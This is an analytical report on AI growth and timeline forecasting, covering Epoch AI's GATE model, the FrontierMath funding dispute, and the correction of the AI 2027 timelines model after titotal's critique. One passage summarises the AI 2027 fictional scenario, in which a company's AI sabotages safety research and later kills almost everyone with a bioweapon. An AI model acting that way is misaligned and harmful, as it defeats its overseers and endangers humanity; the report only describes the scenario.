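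One reason is that if AI can do researchers' work, more output pays for more AI researchers, whose discoveries raise output further. In standard growth models, this loop accelerates growth unless new ideas become too hard to find.

Another is that companies could build AI workers much faster than the human population grows. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that, even without new technology, growth would exceed 30% a year if

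cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that society saves and invests. They put the cost at about $15,000, assuming that AI needs as much computation as one central estimate for the human brain. The required saving rate is then about 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country. But if the brain does ten times as much computation, society would have to save everything it produces. The authors accepted that explosive growth looked unlikely in that case at 2023 prices, though they expected computing to get cheaper.

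Their remaining reason addresses the bottleneck objection directly. Suppose AI does unlimited amounts of some tasks, people move into the rest, and u is the share of tasks that AI can't do. Output then rises by a factor of

u^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

In the two-task example, u is ½ and ρ is −1, which gives the factor of 4 in the table. If only 10% of tasks remain and ρ is still −1, output rises 100-fold, which averages more than 30% growth a year if it happens within about 17 years. In a less favourable case, with 25% of tasks remaining and ρ at −2, output rises eightfold, which would have to happen within about eight years to average the same growth.

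They then judged how likely each objection was to prevent explosive growth:

| Objection | Verdict | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | Unlikely | The rewards are too large for lasting worldwide limits |
| Land, energy or capital will run short | Unlikely | Energy use could grow about 1,000-fold |
| Automation will be slow | Unlikely | The last tasks automated add the most output |
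| AI will be too unreliable to use widely | Unlikely | This would probably protect too few tasks |
| Official statistics will miss the growth | Unlikely | Statistical agencies would adapt |
| Research will get too hard | Very unlikely | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas |
| People will prefer human-made goods | Very unlikely | Output could still rise at least eightfold |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | None could replace human labour in general |
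| Physics limits growth | Very unlikely | The limits are still far away |

Even so, Erdil and Besiroglu rated explosive growth this century only "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all work. Several objections that are each unlikely can add up to a serious obstacle. For example, if five independent objections each had a 15% chance of being right, there would be a 56% chance that at least one was. They thought the objections they considered overlapped, which makes the combined chance smaller than this calculation suggests.

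Epoch AI's reply to the objection about regulation is one of its weaker ones. It cites Britain's failure to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving during the Industrial Revolution. That example shows that technology is hard to keep secret, but a country can require human doctors and judges without keeping any secrets. If many countries separately did so, some tasks would still be left to people.

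The bottleneck formula is useful, but it doesn't refute Acemoglu. If AI does only 4.6% of tasks, an unlimited supply of those tasks raises output by 13%, or about 1.2% a year over ten years, using the value of ρ that Epoch later chose for GATE. Acemoglu estimated what AI would profitably do within a decade, while Erdil and Besiroglu asked what would happen if AI could do almost everything.

### How GATE works

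Epoch released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model in March 2025. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which spending on AI automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for more AI.

The loop starts with effective compute, the amount of calculation available each year, adjusted for improvements in software. It changes each year by

change in C = g × C − δ × C + I × H × S

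Here C is effective compute and g is the growth rate of software efficiency, S. δ is 0.3 because about 30% of the hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year. I is investment in new chips, and H is the amount of calculation a dollar buys. Better software gets more out of every chip already in use, but better hardware helps only with new purchases. Spending on research raises both S and H, with diminishing returns.

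GATE also makes rapid expansion expensive. With one possible choice of settings (an exponent of 3 and an adjustment time of one year), each new chip costs 2.3 times the normal price if the number added in a year equals the world's existing stock, and seven times the normal price if it is three times that stock.

Some of the compute goes into training models, and larger training runs automate more tasks. Between a starting point and full automation, the share of tasks that AI can do is

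share = a₀ + (1 − a₀) × [1 − log₁₀(F/X)/d]

where a₀ is the share already automated, X is the compute behind the best model, F is the compute needed to automate everything, and d is the distance from start to finish in powers of ten. Suppose a₀ is 10%, d is 8, and the best model has a ten-thousandth of the compute needed for full automation. AI can then do 55% of tasks. Each further tenfold increase in X adds about 11 percentage points.

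The rest of the compute runs "digital workers". Dividing the compute assigned to a task by the amount needed to match one person gives their number. GATE adds them to the human workers on each task and combines all the tasks with the same kind of formula as in the two-task example, using ρ = −0.65. Output is then

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

where W is this combined labour, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and A is the general level of technology, which stays constant. Finally, an imaginary "social planner" divides output between consumption and investment to give households the best possible consumption over many decades.

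Epoch AI's GATE model includes complementary tasks and the cost of expanding quickly, two of the economists' main concerns. It leaves out regulation, shortages of training data, competition between companies, and new jobs people might invent for themselves. It assumes AI can do physical work without robots. It also leaves out AI's effect on technology outside computing, an effect that would make growth faster.

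### Results that Epoch did not believe

With the model's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Annual growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% once AI has automated 50–70%. In the model, the ideal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) called the 2027 growth figure extremely unlikely to be correct. But they concluded that Baumol effects are "overrated", because growth in the model usually stayed fast even with tighter bottlenecks. They also tested three optional changes together: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research and so invest less; investors see a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks; and people cannot move out of automated work. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI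 has automated 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

This test is weaker than it seems because none of the three options allows for tasks that AI can't automate. The uncertainty option changes what investors believe, but in the model AI still eventually automates everything.

The growth rate also depends on how quickly tasks are automated. By the formula above, automating 30% of tasks raises combined labour about 2.5-fold at most, and output by about 80% if ordinary capital stays the same. That is 22% annual growth if spread over three years, but 6% over ten. GATE produces the faster path partly because its planner immediately invests a huge share of world output in AI. Nobody is investing on that scale. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts US spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share.

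Potlogea and Ho took the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They admitted that they could not fully explain it and that investors might see something the model misses. The possibility that the model misses something deserves more weight than they gave it, because investment is one of the few GATE outputs that anyone can already check.

The value of ρ is also uncertain, because Epoch took it from research on how easily businesses replace workers with machines, not on how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If AI can't do 10% of tasks, output rises about 345-fold with ρ at −0.65 but only 32-fold at −2. Even a 32-fold rise is very large, so the bottleneck objection is much weaker once AI can do 90% of tasks, but this doesn't answer the objections about how soon that will happen.

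### Replies to GATE's critics

Epoch AI invited criticism from economists. Its launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), thanked Ben Golub and Ryan Greenblatt for extensive reviews, and Chad Jones (of the weak-links paper), Tyler Cowen and Anton Korinek for feedback. Epoch also hosts Golub's review on its website.

Golub, an economist, recommended publication and praised the model's treatment of hardware, software and bottlenecks. His most important criticism was that the model holds ρ constant. AI that now helps experienced staff might later manage or replace them, and he thought allowing for this could overturn many of the model's predictions. He also disliked the idea of accumulating digital "workers", since companies really accumulate software and chips. He wanted Epoch to study how taxes, subsidies and AI risks would alter the path of investment.

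Golub seems to have reviewed a draft, because a sentence he quotes is worded slightly differently in the released paper. That paper acknowledges that the relationship between people and AI will probably change over time, citing a study Golub had recommended on this point, and describes the accumulation of labour as a metaphor. These passages look like clarifications made in response to him, but the authors do not say so. They kept ρ constant and left the other extensions for future work.

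Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *On not feeling the AGI* that Epoch had ignored regulatory, legal and social friction and so left out the questions that matter most if AI does not take off quickly, though he acknowledged that the paper said so itself. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the hosts of an economics podcast reacted with disbelief to the 23% figure. Epoch AI says in its documentation for GATE that the outputs are not its forecasts and that the exact numbers are unreliable. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats 23% as a prediction, but it makes GATE weaker evidence against the skeptics.

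Potlogea and Ho also pointed out that critics attack GATE from both sides, since some AI researchers find it too cautious, but that does not show that its errors cancel out. They argued more convincingly that modellers who keep adding obstacles could end up forcing the answer they want. However, modellers could also do this by choosing which obstacles to leave out.

Epoch AI wrote that it had added the three options to its GATE model because the early results looked too extreme, so its own doubts probably explain those changes better than any published critique does. At launch, it promised a detailed technical study of GATE's predictions and work on the model's main limitations. The essay by Potlogea and Ho covers some of this, but Epoch does not appear to have released a revised model. About a year after the launch, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* described GATE as having more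 than forty parameters and options that made it especially unstable.

### Ordinary jobs or research?

GATE's omission of most scientific progress would be serious if AI contributed mainly to research, as leaders of AI companies often suggest it will. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagreed in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, expecting most of the value to come from AI doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy.

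Erdil and Barnett argued that research and development has historically accounted for only about 20% of growth in labour productivity, as the forum post *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises their case. They also argued that most of a researcher's work isn't pure reasoning and requires acting independently, handling images and other media, and keeping track of long projects. AI that could do all this could also do most other jobs, which are worth far more in total.

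Some readers answered that economic value is too narrow a measure, because a cure for cancer would be worth more to humanity than it added to GDP. One author replied that the essay was about formal research, not technological progress as a whole, which also depends on infrastructure, tools and people who put inventions to use. This clarification is useful, but it narrows the claim. Even if AI-driven research directly causes only a small part of growth, it could still determine when AI can do everyone else's job.

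This is why the argument about a "software intelligence explosion" matters here. In that scenario, AI improves its own software so quickly that it needs few additional chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* found some evidence for the accelerating returns this would require, but judged the data weak and the models flawed. Erdil and Barnett's historical figure can't show whether AI would achieve such returns, because it comes from a period when people did the research.

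### Epoch's economic work in 2026

Epoch's assumptions about research became more cautious in July 2026. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) noted that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one discovery. Millions of AI researchers may therefore achieve little unless someone can divide the work into useful pieces and combine the results.

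Earlier models partly accounted for this. In the 2023 review, the pace of progress is proportional to research spending raised to a power, λ. If λ is ½, a million times as much research makes progress 1,000 times faster. These diminishing returns slow progress but never cap it, whereas Trammell thinks the difficulty of dividing the work could impose a cap. That possibility weakens the argument that automated research will lead to explosive growth. It weakens the argument based on automating ordinary jobs much less, because a million AI accountants can serve different clients.

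Other Epoch studies have tested the practical objections with data, with mixed results. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen 13-fold per year since 2023, which supports the 2023 review's expectation that AI workers would get cheaper. In October, Epoch estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million leading AI agents at once. Even if each agent replaced one person, they would replace only 1–5% of the world's workers, although the chips could run billions of smaller, more efficient models.

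Physical investment may also slow growth more than GATE's default results suggest. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds a year to construction time. In its example, this delays a very large computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

One 2026 finding gives some support to an objection that the 2023 review had rated unlikely. Epoch calculated that official statistics understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028, which would be large by normal standards but far too small to hide growth of 30% a year.

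Epoch has also begun to measure automation more directly. In an August survey of 1,106 employed Americans, one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. Epoch's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far AI can already do each one. With such data, Epoch could eventually replace GATE's assumed link between computing power and automation with an observed one.

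This work is hard to trace to particular critics. The limits on dividing up research resemble the economists' bottlenecks, but Trammell had already been studying AI and growth for years. He and Korinek published a review of the subject in 2020, and Erdil and Besiroglu drew on it in their own review.

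## How does Epoch AI handle disagreement among its staff and doubts about its independence?

Some of the Epoch work discussed so far represents only the views of the people who wrote it. For example, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published the list of AI research tasks under their own names in Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*. The newsletter's home page has a standing notice that the essays give their authors' views and that Epoch as a whole may not endorse them, unlike its formal reports and papers.

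Erdil introduced the newsletter in *Announcing Gradient Updates* (2024) as a place for less formal work and wrote most of the early issues. The disclaimer was still in use in July 2026, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarised an essay in which Denain and Ho complained that people who predict nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft rarely analyse how hard these are to build.

Epoch researchers also argue with each other on a podcast, Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*. The clearest example is an episode on when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) will arrive. Epoch released it on 28 March 2025, according to the forum post *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*

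### Erdil against Barnett

In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett compared their median estimates of when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett thought they were close to the two extremes within Epoch, but said that people outside it, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, expected dramatic change much sooner than he did.

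Erdil's main reason was that he saw no clear trend in what he called agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt when something goes wrong. In five years, AI had gone from hopeless to excellent at mathematics and competitive programming, but its agency had improved far less. He described a puzzle by Colin Fraser, who tests the limits of language models. One of several numbered files contains a password, and opening a file costs a dollar. The model is told that if a file is empty, every lower-numbered file is empty too. The password must therefore be in the highest-numbered file, but the reasoning models of the time opened files at random.

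Barnett agreed that the models had these faults and expected developers to fix them within a few years. Models kept beating benchmarks soon after people proposed them, and he had been surprised before by how well language models could converse. He also suggested counting the big abilities that AI had acquired in about ten years: playing games, using language, and mathematical reasoning. If it lacked only two to four more, AI might have them all in another 10 to 15 years.

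Erdil replied that those three advances had come while the computing power used for training grew a billionfold, or about a thousandfold for each advance. He expected it to grow a little more than another thousandfold by 2030, enough for perhaps one more advance, and more slowly after that. He doubted that the next advance would be agency. At a thousandfold per advance, three more would require another billionfold increase. Barnett conceded that this was a very good point. But three past advances are too few to establish a rate, and someone else might divide the same progress into two advances or six.

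Their forecasts for the next few years differed less than their medians did. Erdil gave about a 15% chance that AI would match the human brain by 2030, and he thought this was more likely to happen in the next five years than in any other five-year period. His median was so much later because he put a lot of probability on the distant future, in case the problem turned out to be much harder than it looked.

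Erdil said he would change his mind if he saw rapid improvement on a test of agency that he trusted, or if models suddenly got much better at Pokémon games, especially unfamiliar ones for which they had no walkthrough. Barnett traced the dispute to transfer learning, meaning how far training on one kind of task improves performance on others. The stronger the transfer, the less new data AI needs to learn ordinary work. He also admitted it gave him pause that models had not really learned to stay coherent over long tasks, despite long-standing predictions that they would. Continued failure would presumably have counted against his view.

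Erdil had already changed his forecasts once. In the written dialogue *AI Timelines*, from November 2023, he thought it would take about 40 years to build AI that could do any job that can be done remotely. He and two forecasters who expected it sooner also estimated how much various milestones would change their forecasts. By the podcast he had cut his estimate to about 30 years, and he considered AI companies' fast-growing revenue the most informative evidence of the past year. He had expected the leading companies to need about ten years to reach $30 billion to $100 billion a year, and now thought 2028 or 2029 more likely. Revenue reached the lower figure even sooner. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put annualised revenue in October 2026 at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI.

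### Shared premises

Critics often complain that AI forecasters copy one another. The forum user aog wrote that views on AGI seem "suspiciously correlated", as if they spread through social networks and popular writing, and praised Epoch for creating its own intellectual culture. The podcast supports that praise. Two Epoch colleagues publicly differ by a factor of about three on the most important date, which is strong evidence that Epoch has no party line on it.

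But a group with its own culture can also have its own blind spots. Barnett spoke of a "standard Epochean view" that AI will matter mostly by doing ordinary work across the economy, and Erdil shared it. Both thought progress depended heavily on computing power and took for granted that AI would eventually do nearly everything people do. That assumption dates from the group's beginnings, when *Announcing Epoch* gave its mission as clarifying "when and how" transformative AI would be developed, but not whether it would be.

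Even Erdil, the more cautious of the two, expected AI to make the economy about 5% larger by 2030 than it would otherwise be, or roughly 1% a year. Acemoglu's estimate is less than a sixth of that pace. Economists who doubt that AI will transform growth would therefore disagree with both sides of the debate. Epoch has since interviewed outsiders on the podcast, including the economist Luis Garicano, which is a better way to test shared assumptions than another debate between colleagues.

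### Who had seen the FrontierMath problems?

The dispute over FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, was about trust. More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems under strict instructions to keep them secret. Many did not know that OpenAI, whose models would be tested on the benchmark, was paying for the problems and would receive the solutions.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch announces FrontierMath without naming OpenAI, having asked for permission to do so |
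| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces its o3 model with a record FrontierMath score of about 25%; Epoch, now with permission, discloses the partnership |
| January 2025 | Critics object that contributors were kept in the dark; Epoch explains who owns the problems and who can see them |

The timing made the arrangement look worse, as The Decoder's headline *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* suggests. Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch co-founder, apologised online. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the source of the money or OpenAI's access, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

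Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but the contract never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch told some of them, but many mathematicians never learned that any AI company was involved.

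Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but the agreement was only verbal. Critics wanted it in writing, and some pointed out that it didn't stop OpenAI from running the test repeatedly while making small changes to its models and keeping those that raised the score. An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3, but outsiders had no way to check.

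Epoch's main safeguard was a held-back set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. This set was still in development in January 2025. Besiroglu at first described it as if it already existed and OpenAI had not seen it, but Epoch's lead mathematician said around the same time that it was unfinished, and Epoch's formal statement confirmed this.

The held-back set would also probably miss a modest advantage, though it could expose a model that had memorised the answers. If a model scores 25% on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between that score and its score on the 50 held-back problems, even if the two sets are equally difficult.

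### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. It has kept up the public disclosures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from 2026, states on the results page that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and commits the group to disclosing any sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. Before accepting a partner, Epoch also asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It is harder for outsiders to verify whether Epoch has told every new contributor in advance.

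The list gives amounts for most donations but none for commercial work, so readers can't tell how much Epoch earns from the companies it tests. It may also leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that it will have more money if AI takes off, when its work would matter most. These investments give a group that forecasts AI progress a financial stake in that progress. They are part of a diversified portfolio, but Epoch does not give their size.

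Epoch also changed the terms of access for a newer benchmark made of unsolved mathematics problems. AI companies can pay to use the programs that check proposed solutions. On its *FrontierMath* page for these problems, Epoch promises to grant this access uniformly and never exclusively to one customer. OpenAI is a customer, but its rivals can buy the same access. This is the most useful change because it removes unequal access rather than only disclosing it. The old terms still apply to the original problems.

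None of these measures would have caught a serious fault later found in the original benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. If a third of the answers were wrong, even a perfect mathematician could have scored only about 67%. The errors probably survived partly because only a handful of problems are public and Epoch can't freely show the rest to outside experts. Epoch published the extent of the errors and kept the old version available, and it lists a "FrontierMath data audit" among its 2026 work for OpenAI. Before the dispute, readers might not have learned that OpenAI, whose models take the test, was also involved in checking it.

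### The Mechanize departure

A few weeks after the podcast, Erdil and Barnett, who had disagreed widely about timelines, founded Mechanize with Besiroglu. Its aim was to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data that would help AI automate the whole economy. Fortune reported that Barnett had left Epoch by then.

The plan followed closely from what Erdil and Barnett had said at Epoch. On the podcast, Erdil had thought it more than 80% likely that a huge supply of records of AI models making and carrying out plans could largely fix the models' lack of agency, but nobody had such data. Barnett described the company as a bet on the case for broad automation that he and Erdil had made in their Epoch essay.

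Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor". Other critics objected that donors worried about AI's dangers had funded the training and helped build the reputations of people who now wanted to speed AI up. Some wondered whether Mechanize would use Epoch's benchmarks and whether it would pay for them. Defenders answered that Epoch studied AI without taking sides, and that the founders had never hidden their doubts about the standard arguments for AI risk.

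The defenders were right about the founders, whose opinions were on record. The donors' complaint has more force, because Epoch had raised money and recruited staff in the effective altruism community, where many people assumed that it shared their concerns. Anyone citing Epoch's review of explosive growth or its GATE model should also know that Erdil and Besiroglu, who wrote the review and helped to build GATE, then founded a company that would profit if automation brought such growth. This is weak evidence of bias, because they took the possibility seriously before they had a company to promote.

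Epoch publicly shared the announcement and wished its former colleagues luck. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, stayed and said that Epoch's staff held a range of views, which he thought helped them work out what would happen. Speaking for himself, he said he had become more skeptical of AI risk and favoured faster development, partly so that his older relatives could benefit. This drew further criticism from people who thought someone in his position should weigh everyone's interests equally.

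The episode does not appear to have led to any new rule. On its funding page, Epoch now describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good and its staff as divided. But in February 2025, two months before the departure, the page already included the pledge not to lobby or take a stance on policy and the acknowledgement that staff disagree. Epoch has announced no limits on what researchers may do after they leave, such as the waiting periods some governments impose on former officials, and no requirement that they disclose business plans related to their research. Its largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), continued its support, giving $8.5 million in April 2025, the month of the announcement, and another $22.7 million in October 2026.

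## What did the authors of AI 2027 correct in their model, and what did they defend?

Epoch AI told readers not to treat GATE's numbers as forecasts, but the AI Futures Project published a model to show why the year in the title of *AI 2027* was plausible. In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, reviewed the model's code and concluded that the model was bad. The project corrected several errors, defended the model's main assumptions, and replaced the model six months later.

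### The story and the two methods behind it

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025. In early 2026 its AI speeds up its software research by 50%. By March 2027 AI can do all of OpenBrain's programming, and by December the company has superintelligence. China has stolen one of OpenBrain's models, so the company is reluctant to slow down when its AI shows signs of sabotaging safety research. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company races ahead, and in 2030 its AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, it slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, and its AI turns out to be safe. Kokotajlo and Lifland called themselves "highly uncertain" when they announced the story.

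The AI 2027 team chose 2027 before building its timelines model. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Lifland said that work on the story began in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. His median had moved later by the time they published, but redating the story would have taken a lot of work. Lifland said the timelines model mostly explained the team's reasoning. A fault in the model therefore doesn't refute the team's original reasons for choosing 2027, but the model isn't independent support for that year either.

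AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* describes two methods for predicting when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI that can do any programming task the leading company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. It would be as useful as 30 copies of every programmer at the company, each working 30 times as fast.

The time-horizon method extends METR's trend from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, initially doubling about every 4.5 months, to the horizon that the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need. Lifland put this at ten years, and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic at six weeks. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take as long as the last, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time, and a 10% chance that doublings would slow down. The model then brings the date forward to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

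The benchmarks-and-gaps method, which the authors preferred, starts by estimating when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems. It then extends the time-horizon trend to month-long tasks with clear instructions. Finally, it adds time for AI to gain the other abilities it would need to be a superhuman coder, such as handling more complex engineering. Under the forecasters' central guesses, the last two steps add about two years, not counting any speedup from AI helping with the research.

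### A curve with a built-in deadline

The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* responds to the complaint that the group relied too much on straight lines by calling a straight line a great place to start, but Titotal's main objection was to the version of the model that uses a curve instead.

Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less time, so that the next takes 5.4 months, the one after it 4.86, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

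6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total never exceeds 6 / 0.1 = 60 months, however large n becomes. The table starts from a 15-minute horizon and uses a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Months if every doubling takes 6 months | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 56 | 38 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 98 | 49 |
| 1,000 years | 22.9 | 138 | 55 |
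| 1 trillion years | 52.8 | 317 | 59.8 |

When each doubling takes less time than the last, raising the target from ten years to a trillion years changes the date by less than a year. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as in the model, all the doublings together take at most 45 months. The starting point hardly matters either. When a Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

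The AI 2027 team replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. They thought the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would improve much more slowly. This is a good answer, because going from 15 minutes down to 15 nanoseconds takes about 36 halvings. If each earlier doubling took longer by the same rule, the first would last nearly 22 years, and the horizon would take about 217 years to reach infinity.

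The answer does not justify the 10% figure, and the deadline depends heavily on it. With a first doubling of 6 months, the deadline is 120 months if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, and 30 months if each takes 20% less. The original model fixed the figure at 10% in every superexponential run. Lifland told AXRP that the choice had been crude and had seemed "roughly reasonable". By the time titotal published, Lifland had released an update that allowed the figure to vary.

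### Why should progress speed up?

Titotal thought all four arguments for the bend were weak. One was that AI companies now release models sooner after training them. Titotal pointed out that this makes progress look faster than it is, because companies used to hold models back, so those models appear on the graph later than they were made. The authors accepted this and removed the argument.

AI 2027 also cited the recent acceleration in METR's data. Titotal replied that training AI specifically to carry out long tasks might have given a one-time boost, or started a faster but steady trend. Its authors agreed that the acceleration was weak evidence and said they relied more on conceptual arguments.

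One conceptual argument in AI 2027 was that as tasks get longer, extending them further requires fewer new skills. Someone who can manage a one-month project has already learned to plan, break up the work and notice mistakes, so a two-month project should require little more. Titotal doubted this, especially for AI trained on examples, because there are many tutorials for short tasks and few for year-long ones. AI 2027's reply was that planning and correcting errors help with every long task, whereas short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge.

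The remaining argument for superexponential growth was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length must have an infinite time horizon. AI 2027 did not fully endorse this argument at first. Its team later made it central and said they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. They also explained that they measure a task by how long it takes people, so an AI with an infinite horizon need not solve infinitely hard problems, only match people on everything people can do.

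That clarification answers titotal's objection that an infinite task makes no sense. But the argument shows only that the curve must bend at some point if such AI ever arrives. It gives no reason for a bend in 2025 or for a steady 10% reduction. Lifland tested the steady reduction by estimating how hard various doublings would be before checking what his estimates implied. They suggested that the curve bends too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He kept the curve because he found no better one that was equally simple.

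Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's results, and they matched almost equally well, so the data could not settle which to use. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. Titotal also drew six possible futures, with superhuman coders arriving anywhere from 2026 to never. The authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have fit well on their own blog. They still thought it better to choose a curve by argument than to leave out a possibility they took seriously.

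### Two errors about AI speeding up research

Titotal's most productive objection was to how the model lets AI accelerate its own development. At the model's start, AI makes research about 1.1 times as fast. In Lifland's version, that multiplier rises to 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives, and a formula sets the values in between.

Titotal ran the formula backwards and got values below 1 for earlier years, which would mean AI had been slowing research down. The results also implied research was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated a gain of 3–30%.

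The authors found that the code did not do what Lifland had intended. It should have applied the formula only to the extra speed above 1. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the two versions give

- as coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06
- as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The published model therefore had AI tripling the speed of research at a stage when Lifland meant the speed to nearly double. Fixing this delayed the median forecast for a superhuman coder by nine months. The corrected superexponential curve also fitted METR's past data much better, although the authors admitted that this was partly luck because they had not checked the fit before publishing.

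The model contained another error of the same kind, which titotal had not identified. The authors had assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. But researchers use up the easy discoveries first, so later gains require more work. As an extreme example, Lifland told AXRP that an AI that would speed up today's research a millionfold would achieve little if software were already close to its theoretical limit. The authors corrected this error in the next model. They do not say who first noticed it, but Lifland credits comments Peter Johnson made before titotal's with leading him to problems in the model.

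### The graph that didn't come from the model

The *AI 2027* website had a graph of METR's data with a curve rising steeply towards 2027. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's drafts to make them more engaging, presented a version of it as the project's prediction. Kokotajlo posted that new results seemed consistent with it.

Titotal found that neither method had produced the curve. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The graph left out the two oldest AI systems in METR's data, which would have made the fit look worse, and it showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland confirmed that he had meant the curve only as a rough illustration and had planned to replace it with a real run of the model, but ran out of time. The authors later found that the illustration also contained a bug and did not match its caption.

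They apologised and published a revised graph that included runs of the model. They also argued that the mistake had understated their case. The curve they had drawn was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so new AI systems that kept up with it were progressing faster than in a typical run. That is true, but it supports only the model's short-term pace. An exponential trend with a short, constant doubling time could have passed through the same points, and the authors agreed that the results gave little evidence about whether growth was superexponential.

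### The bounty and the smaller points

Lifland replied soon after the critique appeared, speaking for himself and Kokotajlo. He thanked titotal, awarded a $500 bounty for the mistakes found, and promised to fix most of them. He still considered the model the best available and challenged others to produce a better one. He wrote that the critique did not overturn the conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that it did not significantly move their overall median. He later crossed out the claim about the median and added that changes prompted by titotal might plausibly move it significantly.

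According to the authors' full reply months later, fixing everything that titotal and Johnson had found, along with a few smaller problems, lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30% in the time-horizon method with Lifland's settings. The conclusion still held, mainly because it was so modest. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027* had said only that 2027 had a substantial chance, which the lower figure does not contradict.

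The reply also dealt with many lesser objections:

| Titotal's objection | The authors' answer | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| The "exponential" case also accelerates once AI speeds up research | True; they reworded the explanation | Clarification |
| The curve fitted to RE-Bench scores never enters the simulation | It informed their guesses; they said so more clearly and later dropped RE-Bench | Clarification, then method change |
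| Fitted freely, that curve levels off far below human performance | People had already scored higher, so such a low ceiling made no sense | Rebuttal |
| The starting horizon has no margin of error | Perhaps it should, but this would change little | Rebuttal |
| The model has too many settings for 11 data points | Leaving factors out would only hide the guesswork | Rebuttal |
| The authors explored too few runs of the model | They agreed and built an interactive website | Method change |

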